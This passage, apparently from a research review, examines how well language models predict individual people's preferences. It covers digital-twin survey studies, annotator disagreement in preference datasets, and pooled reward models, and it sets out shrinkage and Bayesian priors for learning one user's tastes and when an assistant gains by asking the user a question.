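Predicting the item mean for everyone makes s zero and the error 1. In the mega-study, r is about 0.21 (the square root of 4.44%) and s is typically about 0.63, which gives an error of 1.13. The error would be smallest, at 0.96, if s equaled r. The twins therefore vary less than people do, but about three times as much as their information about individuals justifies. Peng and colleagues blame the narrow spread on the base model's excessive influence, which is a fair criticism if the aim is to reproduce a population. But a model with so little usable information would predict one person better by staying even closer to the human average.

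In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable, and the remaining 38.8% was noise, which no model could predict. The estimate comes from 49 questions that participants answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. It assumes that a deviation consists of a stable part plus independent noise, so that the correlation between the deviations on the two occasions equals the stable part's share of the variance. Noise here includes any genuine change of mind within the month.

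Of the 61.2 points, 6.4 are person signal and 54.8 are person-by-item signal, so most of the stable difference between people's answers is specific to the question rather than a general tendency to answer high or low. The percentages leave out the item mean because the calculation subtracts it first. Its size relative to the other parts depends on the questions chosen. It could be very large in a survey of questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether they want their luggage to arrive.

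The language model had each participant's record but not their earlier answers to these 49 questions. It recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A participant's earlier answer to the same question recovered 88% of the person signal and 58% of the person-by-item signal. These figures are below 100% because a single earlier answer also contains noise. Much of what the model missed was therefore predictable, at least from the person's earlier answers.

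### What a fuller description adds

On the mega-study, the de-meaned R² rose from 0.10% with the empty persona to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. The full record, with its hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money, explained about twice as much variance as the 14 demographic facts but left over 95% unexplained. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.19% and 3.44%.

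The records may lack the relevant information, or the model may fail to use it. Ahn and colleagues examined this with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of everything in the record and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. It reached 9.00% on the mega-study and 15.35% on Twin-2K-500, about two and three times the language model's figures, respectively. But the regression learned its weights from other participants' answers to the same question it was predicting. The language model had no such answers, and an assistant facing a new request usually wouldn't either.

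In a similar comparison by Peng and colleagues, decision trees needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation with human answers, and even with 650 people the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. An R² of 9% corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, so two quite different methods give similar estimates of how much these records can reveal. The language model evidently doesn't use all of that information. But most of the stable signal may not be in the records at all, since the regression's 15.35% on Twin-2K-500 is only a quarter of the 61.2% that a perfect predictor could reach.

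How much a model recovers also depends heavily on the question's topic. On the ten of the 49 repeated questions that asked whether participants supported particular policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of variance that were person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. This is probably because the records include party and ideology, which bear directly on policy, but contain nothing as relevant to many of the other questions. Ahn and colleagues caution that their data can't confirm this. The advantage may not extend to politics in general, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

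Further training on human answers did not help in the two cases where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after. On the mega-study, it widened the typical spread of predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but recovery of person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. On Twin-2K-500, recovery fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. As we saw earlier, training on survey answers can bring the variety of a model's output close to the human level, but these results show that the model can still attribute the answers to the wrong people.

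### The more favourable evidence from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They built an AI that interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, which measures American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both quote the original main result, that a model given someone's interview reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as they did themselves two weeks later.

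Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the share of 150 survey questions on which each method exactly matched a person's answer. The last column divides that share by people's consistency in their own answers.

| Method | Exact matches | Relative to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
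| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing by people's own consistency raises every method's score, including those of methods that ignore the person. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The same problem affects the first, favourable evaluation of the Twin-2K-500 twins. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed it, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while predicting the item mean for everyone reached 92.6%.

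Park and colleagues' original correlations were also far higher than 0.2, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even when the predictions contain nothing specific to the person, as with the three travellers in the opening section. The item means for the window seat, the early departure and the overnight layover were 7, 5 and 3. Across these questions, they correlate at 1.00 with Chloe's ratings and 0.97 with Ben's, but at −0.87 with those of Ana, the atypical one. For the layover, the prediction is 3 for all three people, so it cannot track any difference between them. In the mega-study, the item mean had an average correlation of 0.415 with a person's answers across questions, higher than the twins' 0.350.

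Even so, the interviews closed half of the gap between how accurately the most common answer predicted people's responses and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Interviews and survey answers together closed two thirds. Simulations based on demographics matched a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interview and survey data matched the generic one 64% of the time and the actual person 73% of the time. The interview and survey data thus made the model resemble the individual more than its own default, the opposite of what happened in the mega-study.

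The newer model may explain some of this difference, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because Park and colleagues originally used the much older GPT-4o. A better explanation is how closely the personal information related to the questions. In an interview, a participant directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. Someone who says they are a full-time student, for example, probably has no workplace supervisor. The researchers had removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but not those whose answers came up in conversation.

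The survey answers could be even more closely related to each other. When predicting whether a participant thought sex before marriage was wrong, the model had access to the same person's view of sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. The mega-study instead used general questionnaires to predict reactions to new and mostly unrelated situations.

Results on other tasks fit this explanation. For personality traits, the average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with interview and survey data, with every question about the trait being predicted removed from the input. The extra data did not help in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone. The average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics, 0.29 with all the data, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice. There was some room for improvement, since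 people's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21. A two-hour interview about someone's life evidently reveals a good deal about their opinions but not much about how they will divide money.

An assistant may need far less than two hours of material. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the share of exact matches fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcripts with bullet-point summaries reduced it to 68.7%.

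Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it. They report that they designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards.

### Who is easier to predict

The mega-study's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that these groups may be better represented in the models' training text.

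Predictions may also be more accurate for moderates partly because any prediction near the middle will be close to their answers. Strongly religious and firmly partisan people are more often atypical on the topic in question, so a model that relies on its generic prior will misjudge them by more, even if its estimate of the average person is perfect.

Some people are also less predictable to begin with. In Park and colleagues' data, the share of questions that people answered the same way twice differed by 3.5 percentage points between the most and least consistent educational groups, and by 3.9 points between income groups. When the model had only demographics, its accuracy differed by 6.9 points across educational groups and 3.7 across income groups. With interviews and survey answers, these gaps shrank to 2.7 and 2.6 points. The gap between political ideologies also shrank, from 7.9 points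 to 5.2, which is about how much the ideological groups differed in their own consistency. Information about the individual thus seems to help most where the generic prior fits worst. Religious attendance was an exception, with the gap growing from 2.7 points to 3.9.

### From survey answers to requests

Researchers tend to write survey questions on which they expect people to differ, because they learn little from a question that everyone answers alike. But nearly everyone shares many of the wishes involved in an everyday task, so the typical person is probably a better guide to a good hotel booking than to an opinion about hiring algorithms. As with Ana's itineraries, an error that shifts all of someone's ratings equally does no harm when an assistant only has to choose between options.

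A request also carries information about the person who makes it. A digital twin answers a question that a researcher wrote for everybody, and its only information about the person comes from an older record. Someone who asks an assistant for a three-week stay in a room with a kitchen, within walking distance of a children's hospital, has revealed more about what they need from this booking than a personality questionnaire could. The 10% that the model recovered from general records may therefore understate what an assistant could infer when its user has just described the problem.

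An assistant that has served someone for a while may also know what the user chose the last time the same decision came up, which is a kind of evidence the twins lacked. Its closest equivalent in Twin-2K-500 is a person's earlier answer to the same question, which recovered nearly six times as much of the person-by-item signal as the model did from the person's whole record.

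## What disagreement among annotators says about individual preference

When survey researchers ask people the same question again a few weeks later, much of each person's difference from the average remains. Developers tune assistants on people's judgements of responses, and they rarely ask an annotator to judge the same responses twice. If two annotators choose different responses, they may have a lasting difference in what they want, which an assistant can adapt to, or one of them may just have clicked carelessly.

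### How developers collect and compare judgements

A preference dataset is a collection of people's judgements, usually of language model responses. Annotators may pick the better of two responses, rank several, or score each one on a scale.

An agreement rate is how often two annotators choose the same response from a pair. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If both choices are equally common, 70% agreement gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

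Many datasets can't supply either figure. Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists it as having one annotator per prompt and no breakdown by individual.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained each annotator's judgements for two datasets that consist mainly of real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and a kappa of 0.268. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5, and a kappa of 0.389. Both kappas give strong disagreements more weight than mild ones. Agreement is better than chance in both datasets, but far from complete.

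On 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. These shares suggest more disagreement than pairwise agreement rates do, partly because four people are more likely than two to include someone who disagrees. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

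### One agreement rate, two explanations

Two panels of annotators can each have a 70% agreement rate for different reasons. In the careless panel, everyone prefers the same response in every pair, but each person picks the other one by mistake 18% of the time. In the divided panel, nobody makes mistakes, but 18% of people firmly prefer the response that the other 82% reject. In either panel, the probability that two members agree is 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%.

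| | Careless panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 70% | 70% |
| Choices that go to the more popular response | 82% | 82% |
| A person repeats their own earlier choice | 70% | 100% |
| People who really prefer the more popular response | 100% | 82% |

An assistant that always gave the popular response would suit everyone in the careless panel but disappoint 18% of the divided panel. Personalization could help that 18%.

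Adding more annotators would not tell the panels apart, because the choices on every pair would still split 82 to 18. Repeated judgements by the same person would. If both slips and real differences are present, and people slip independently and equally often, then

(2p − 1)² = (2b − 1) / (2s − 1)

Here b is the rate at which people agree with each other, s is the rate at which people repeat their own choices, and p is the share who really prefer the more popular response, assumed to be the same for every pair of responses. If b is 0.70 and s is 0.85, p is about 0.88. So about 12% of people really prefer the less popular response, although it receives 18% of the choices.

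Having many annotators judge each pair shows where they disagree, which an average can't. An average agreement of 70% could also come from a dataset in which everyone agrees on 40% of the pairs and splits evenly on the other 60%. Annotator identifiers let researchers check whether a person who chose the shorter answer on one prompt also did so on another. This can reveal a consistent taste even if nobody judges the same pair twice.

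Recent datasets meet some of these conditions. PRISM, a preference dataset from 2023, has identifiers but only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, has identifiers, a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, and 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

It is harder to measure how consistent people are with themselves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to talk with four models at once, then score and rank the models. Participants ranked their highest-scored model first 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is not a pure retest, since scoring and ranking are different tasks, but participants did both in the same sitting, so few can have changed their minds about what they wanted from an assistant. Comparing two people's favourites without allowing for this inconsistency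 would exaggerate how much their tastes differ.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues went through samples of disputed pairs by hand and categorized the likely causes of disagreement. The table gives the share of pairs to which each cause applied. A pair could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
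| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the listed disagreements concern style. One annotator wants 356 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, while another is happy with 53. Differences in values appear mainly in disagreements over safety and refusals, as when one response offers acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other rejects the idea. Disagreements over safety and refusals are much more common in MultiPref, so the share of disagreement that concerns values depends heavily on which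 prompts developers include.

These causes call for different remedies. If a prompt is ambiguous, an assistant should ask what the user meant or infer it from the conversation. For example, a user who tells it to pretend to be a database server may want it to behave like one or just introduce itself as one, and a profile of the user's tastes may not help the assistant decide which. But a preference about length probably applies to many requests, so an assistant can learn it once and keep using it.

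*Diverging Preferences* attributes most disagreement to individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers identified how the two responses differed and then judged which differences could have divided the annotators. An annotator might vote against a much longer response because of a lasting taste for brevity, or because of impatience at the end of a shift. The researchers' labels also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Their categories are a good list of what people might disagree about, but finding out how much of the disagreement lasts would require testing the same annotators again.

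The list also has no row for pairs of equally good responses, where people may choose more or less at random. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences removes many of these cases, but not those in which a single annotator felt strongly.

### Individuals, topics and groups

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system, then held up to about six conversations on subjects of their choice. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, in about 50 words or fewer, and participants scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 68,371 scores, each linked to the profile of the person who gave it.

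The participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. Their average ratings for the importance of these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, and individual ratings ranged widely above and below that.

The models people liked best depended on who was sampled, what they talked about and where they lived. Random samples of 100 participants produced quite different winners among the ten leading models. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these geographic differences may be due to chance, since the ranking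 also changed between random samples.

No model suited a majority. In the US sample, the most widely preferred model was people's favourite at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models on screen. Some of the variation must be inconsistency, because returning participants' scores and rankings often disagreed. But preferences also differed among 14 people, seven religious and seven not, who all asked a model whether God exists, so topic alone doesn't explain the differences.

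Nationality seems to affect people's preferences among AI responses less than one might expect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel advice, and chose among four responses. For most prompts, the options included one response at each end of a scale of values and one in between. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. People's average positions on these scales varied widely within every country, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike.

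Part of that variety is noise. About 14 of each person's 20 choices concerned these two scales, perhaps seven for each. Someone choosing at random seven times would land at least 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale about a quarter of the time. The similarity between countries is more reliable, because averaging over 3,000 people removes most of this noise. It may not extend to contested subjects, since the prompts were deliberately ordinary.

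Other personal characteristics also predict judgements poorly. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) used regression to measure how much of the variation in annotations could be explained by people's demographics, attitudes and experiences. On many language tasks, these characteristics explained under 10%. Some of the variation is noise, so they explain a larger share of the lasting differences between people, but most of those differences would still be unexplained unless the noise was very large. The study also gave language models these characteristics and tested them on survey questions whose answers the characteristics predicted to varying degrees. The best models captured up to 81% of the variation in people's responses, but adding the characteristics to the prompt barely helped when they had little to do with the answers. Digital twins showed the same pattern,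 with party and ideology useful for predicting views on policy but not much else.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Some annotators may have no preference to discover. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether judgements express preferences before deciding how to combine them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, tunes a model with a reward learned from people's judgements.) They draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Psychologists call such answers *non-attitudes*. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

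One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a participant's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all annotations. Participants scored several responses side by side, so a bland greeting may have lost points because a warmer one appeared next to it.

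In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful. The less consistent half of annotators had given ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that such noise can push labels in one direction.

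Another possible explanation is that someone who considers almost every prompt extremely harmful will rate them all near 100 and appear very consistent, because the scale leaves little room to vary. Filtering for consistency could remove people with more permissive views along with careless ones. The 18.6% figure shows that harm labels depend heavily on which annotators developers keep, but not that the filtered labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that annotators' backgrounds and personalities hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

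Repeat tests also can't show whether annotators disagree because they interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" every time, while another consistently rewards practical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a fault in the question, but an assistant may find it useful to know which kind of help a person has in mind.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that developers often treat legitimate differences as noise and discard them. One of its examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A reward model trained toward a single winner would favour one date, even if people accept both.

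To test this, they asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more people. This is weak evidence of plurality because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if those acceptances had fallen at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The participants' written reasons, which often referred to local customs or practical circumstances, are better evidence that they had something definite in mind.

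Accepting several responses is different from disagreeing about them. If a user would be content with any of three answers, an assistant gains little by working out which she likes best.

The two papers are compatible if people's general wishes are firmer than their opinions about particular responses. *PRISM-X* offers some support for this. In 2023, participants wrote a short description of how they wanted an AI system to behave. When they were shown their descriptions again two years later, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Endorsing an old statement is easier than reproducing it, however, and 47% made changes, usually small ones. Also, when similar people scored and ranked four models within minutes, they often favoured one model in their scores and another in their rankings.

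### What a pooled reward model does with a 60/40 split

An assistant that maximises a pooled reward gives everyone the more popular of two responses, even if 40% of people prefer the other. With more than two candidates, the result can be stranger. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives, assuming that annotators compare every pair equally often.

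Suppose 60% of users like a brief answer best, then a detailed one, then a padded one. The other 40% like the detailed answer best, then the padded one, then the brief one. The brief answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The detailed answer beats the brief one only 40% of the time, but everyone prefers it to the padded one, so its average is 70%. Because of the comparisons with the padded answer, which nobody ranks first, the pooled reward model gives the detailed answer the highest score, although 60% of users would rather have the brief one.

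Comparisons also don't show how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. For the minority who need the grant, the information could determine whether they can afford to go. Each comparison counts equally, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone, so collecting more comparisons would not solve this in general.

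Their proposed method, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range signals that something missing from the reward model's input is affecting people's judgements. They tested the method on HH, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses when trained only on the helpfulness judgements, and 77% when trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets without marking which was which, so the method had detected the conflict between them.

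Standard reward models miss much of the disagreement among annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model trained on the majority's scores from HelpSteer2 rated two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' distributional models, which predict a range of scores for each response, were better at recognising the disputed pairs. An assistant could use that range to decide when to ask the user a question. But the range could be wide because users differ or because each user's judgement varies, and it doesn't identify which users want the less popular response.

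### What this implies for personalization

An agreement rate sets a rough limit on how much personalization can gain. If a fraction q of annotators choose the less popular response in a pair, the probability that two of them disagree is 2q(1 − q). If annotators disagree 30% of the time on average, the average q is between 18%, when all pairs are equally divisive, and 30%, when annotators agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. An assistant that always gave the more popular response would therefore match at least 70% of people's choices. Perfect knowledge of each person could add at most 30 percentage points, and less after accounting for annotators' mistakes.

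The limit applies only to the responses that annotators saw. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four responses to the same everyday prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. In the other sets, a religious user who wanted such a response could not choose one, so her comparisons would not reveal that preference. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and Community Alignment uses responses produced this way. Annotators may therefore agree more when the responses are similar, even if their tastes are just as varied. The limit also counts every mismatch equally, whether a student never hears about a grant or only has to skip a paragraph.

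Large, lasting differences between people also don't guarantee that an assistant can learn what each person wants. Kirk, Liu and colleagues tuned one model on the pooled judgements of all the PRISM participants, and a second model that also adapted to each participant's own judgements. When the participants returned, they scored the pooled model 4.33 points out of 100 above the original, and the individually adapted model only 1.46 points above the pooled one. The adapted model had typically learned about each person from six conversations held two years earlier.

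## Starting from typical preferences and learning one person's

Once an assistant has a few of a person's answers, it has two estimates of what she wants: the population mean and her own average so far. The population mean ignores everything particular about her, while her own average rests on a handful of noisy answers. Shrinkage combines the two:

estimate = w × (person's own average) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

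w = n t / (n t + s)

Here n is the number of times she has answered, t is the stable variance between people, and s is the variance of the noise. The weight w on her own answers grows as she gives more of them. It is also larger when the stable differences between people are large, and smaller when their answers are erratic.

### How far to move toward one person

In the repeated survey questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed, t is 0.612 and s is 0.388, as shares of the variance around the item mean. One earlier answer to the same question therefore gets a weight of 0.61, two together get 0.76, and five together get 0.89.

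Ana, the invented traveller who likes layovers, rated an overnight layover 9 in March and 7 in April, and the item mean was 3. After her first answer, the estimate is 3 + 0.61 × 6, or 6.7. After the second, her own average falls from 9 to 8, but the estimate rises slightly, to 6.8, because the April rating is still far above the item mean and confirms that her taste is unusual.

On average, combining the two sources is more accurate than using either alone. If the assistant predicts the population mean for everyone, its average squared error in estimating people's stable preferences is 0.61. If it uses each person's first answer as the estimate, the error is 0.39. Weighting the two by the formula reduces the error to 0.24, and adding a second answer reduces it to 0.15.

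Shrinkage makes estimates for typical people more accurate by reducing the effect of noise in their answers, but it keeps estimates for atypical people too close to the mean. Ana's stable rating is 8, and both estimates are well below it. After one answer, the formula is less accurate on average than taking the answer at face value for anyone whose stable preference is more than about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. If stable preferences follow a bell curve, that is roughly one person in ten.

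The formula assumes that a person's preference doesn't change, that the noise is independent on each occasion and equally large for everyone, and that the population mean and both variances are known. If preferences and noise are both normally distributed, the estimate is exactly the mean of the Bayesian posterior. Otherwise it is only the best weighted average of the two numbers.

The variances also depend on the question. Where nearly everyone wants the same thing, t is close to zero, and an assistant could reasonably treat one odd answer as a slip.

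The most restrictive condition is that n counts only answers to the same question. Answers to unrelated questions mainly reveal the person signal, which is only a small part of the stable variance. An assistant rarely faces the same question twice, since next month's flights will have different times and prices. It needs a way to apply what it learns from one choice to the next.

### A language model's guess as the starting point

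Economists learn one person's preferences with choice models, which describe each option by attributes such as price and travel time and give each attribute a coefficient for how much the person cares about it. Before the person has chosen anything, the coefficients have to come from a prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets that prior from a language model.

One of their tests uses a Swiss survey in which travellers chose between the train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed underground maglev. The researchers give the language model a description of the choice and, optionally, of the traveller. They then ask how many francs this traveller would pay to save an hour, and how much extra they would pay to take the train or the car instead of Swissmetro if the travel time and price were the same. A model can reason about francs, but it would struggle to state coefficients directly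 because they have no natural unit.

A simple conversion turns these amounts into coefficients. If the model answers 30 francs an hour, each minute counts as much as half a franc, and a journey that takes 20 minutes longer has to be 10 francs cheaper to be equally attractive. Adding up an option's attributes, each multiplied by its coefficient, gives its utility u. The probability of choosing option j is then

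P(j) = exp(u_j) / (sum of exp(u) over all the options)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The scale is set so that a price difference of one standard deviation is worth one point of utility.

The researchers then turn the model's guess into a prior by putting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each coefficient. Each choice the traveller makes updates the prior by Bayes' rule, so coefficients that would have predicted the choice become more probable. If she pays 25 francs to save half an hour, values of time above 50 francs an hour gain probability. The same coefficient applies to every trip, so this one choice also changes the predictions for trips she has never considered.

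Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 test users from each. One dataset records real trips in London, and the others are surveys with hypothetical choices. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly at cold start. The last column gives the number of people one would have to survey before a model fitted to their choices predicted better than the language model's prior, as measured by log-loss, the logarithmic penalty from earlier sections.

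| Choice | Uninformed prior | Task description only | With user details | Fitted to other people's choices | Worth in surveyed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro, train or car | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 10 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 6 |
| Petrol or electric car, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 18 |
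| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 12 |

When the language model was given user details, its prior was 5 to 40 points more accurate than an uninformed prior, which centres every coefficient on zero. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, are somewhat inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing. Compared with random guessing, those gains are about 28 and 37 points.

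Measured by log-loss, the language model's prior is about as good as one learned from surveying 6 to 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it matches a survey of at most about 6 people on every dataset except beer, where the estimate is 65, with a plausible range of 19 to 432. A company that already has choices from 50 customers would therefore usually do better to learn typical preferences from them. For a new service with no customers, the language model provides a reasonable start for the price of one call.

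Most of that value came from the description of the task. Measured by log-loss, a prior based on the task description alone was worth about as many surveyed users as one that also used personal details, except on the Swissmetro and beer data. Personal details raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points on the Swissmetro, London and beer data, lowered it by 3 points on credit cards, and made no clear difference on the rest. The London details included car ownership and whether the person had a free travel pass, which directly affect how someone travels. For credit cards, the model had only age, gender and income. As with digital twins, a description seems to help when it is about the decision being made.

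The advantage of the language model's prior also fades quickly on some datasets. On the London, electric car and beer data, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after one observed choice. On the Swissmetro, US car and credit card data, the language model's prior was still 2 to 4 points ahead at the last step that all users reached.

Showing the language model the person's past choices instead of using the choice model was never significantly better in these tests, and was up to 18 points less accurate. However, the language model was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, and a much stronger model might learn more from the same choices.

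### Why overconfident priors slow learning

A prior needs a centre and a width, which represents how far this person might be from the guess. Arcanjo and colleagues had to set the width themselves because the language model was bad at it. When they asked the model for a plausible range for each quantity and used those ranges on the Swissmetro data, accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 70.1% after six observed choices, while with their own prior it rose from 62.5% to 72.4%. Log-loss, where lower is better, fell from 0.883 to 0.842 with the model's ranges and from 0.853 to 0.624 with their own prior. They had to widen the model's ranges about 16-fold before predictions improved as fast as they did with their own prior.

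The shrinkage formula explains why, where t is the variance of people's stable preferences around the starting guess. If an assistant's range is 16 times too narrow, its variance is 256 times too small. Since n and t appear only as a product, it takes 256 answers to get the weight that a single answer should have had. After Ana's first rating of 9, the estimate would move from 3 to 3.04 instead of 6.7. A typical traveller would hardly notice, because the starting guess already fits her. Overconfidence mainly harms atypical people, because the assistant keeps treating their choices as noise.

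Asking the language model several times does not fix this. The researchers asked it eight times per user and used the spread of the answers as the prior's width, but the prior was still far too narrow. The answers vary because the model generates text with some randomness, which has little to do with how much travellers differ. A prior can also be too wide. When the researchers widened the stated ranges 64-fold, accuracy started at 42.3%, and log-loss was still clearly worse after six choices.

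Data on other people give a better estimate of how much preferences vary, and also show how tastes correlate. Arcanjo and colleagues kept the language model's guesses but took the spread and correlations from a model fitted to the rest of the survey. At cold start, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points. But after eleven choices between credit cards, it was 77.5% instead of 70.9%, close to the survey-based model's 77.9%. For beer, it was 78.4% instead of 73.6% after five choices. A language model can thus estimate typical preferences fairly well but still poorly estimate how much people vary, which an assistant needs to know to learn one person's preferences quickly.

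### When asking is worth more than guessing

An assistant can also ask. Decision theorists measure what a question is worth by its *value of information*, a concept from the 1960s that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language model agents:

value of asking = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of the question)

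Suppose an overnight layover saves $150 over a direct flight. For travellers who don't much mind it, the inconvenience is as bad as losing $40, so booking it leaves them $110 better off. For everyone else it is as bad as losing $400, so booking it leaves them $250 worse off. If the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that this traveller doesn't mind, booking the layover without asking has an expected value of 0.2 × $110 − 0.8 × $250, or −$178, so it should book the direct flight. If it asks first, it can book the layover only if she would welcome it, which has an expected value of 0.2 × $110, or $22. It should ask if the time and annoyance of answering amount to less than $22 for her.

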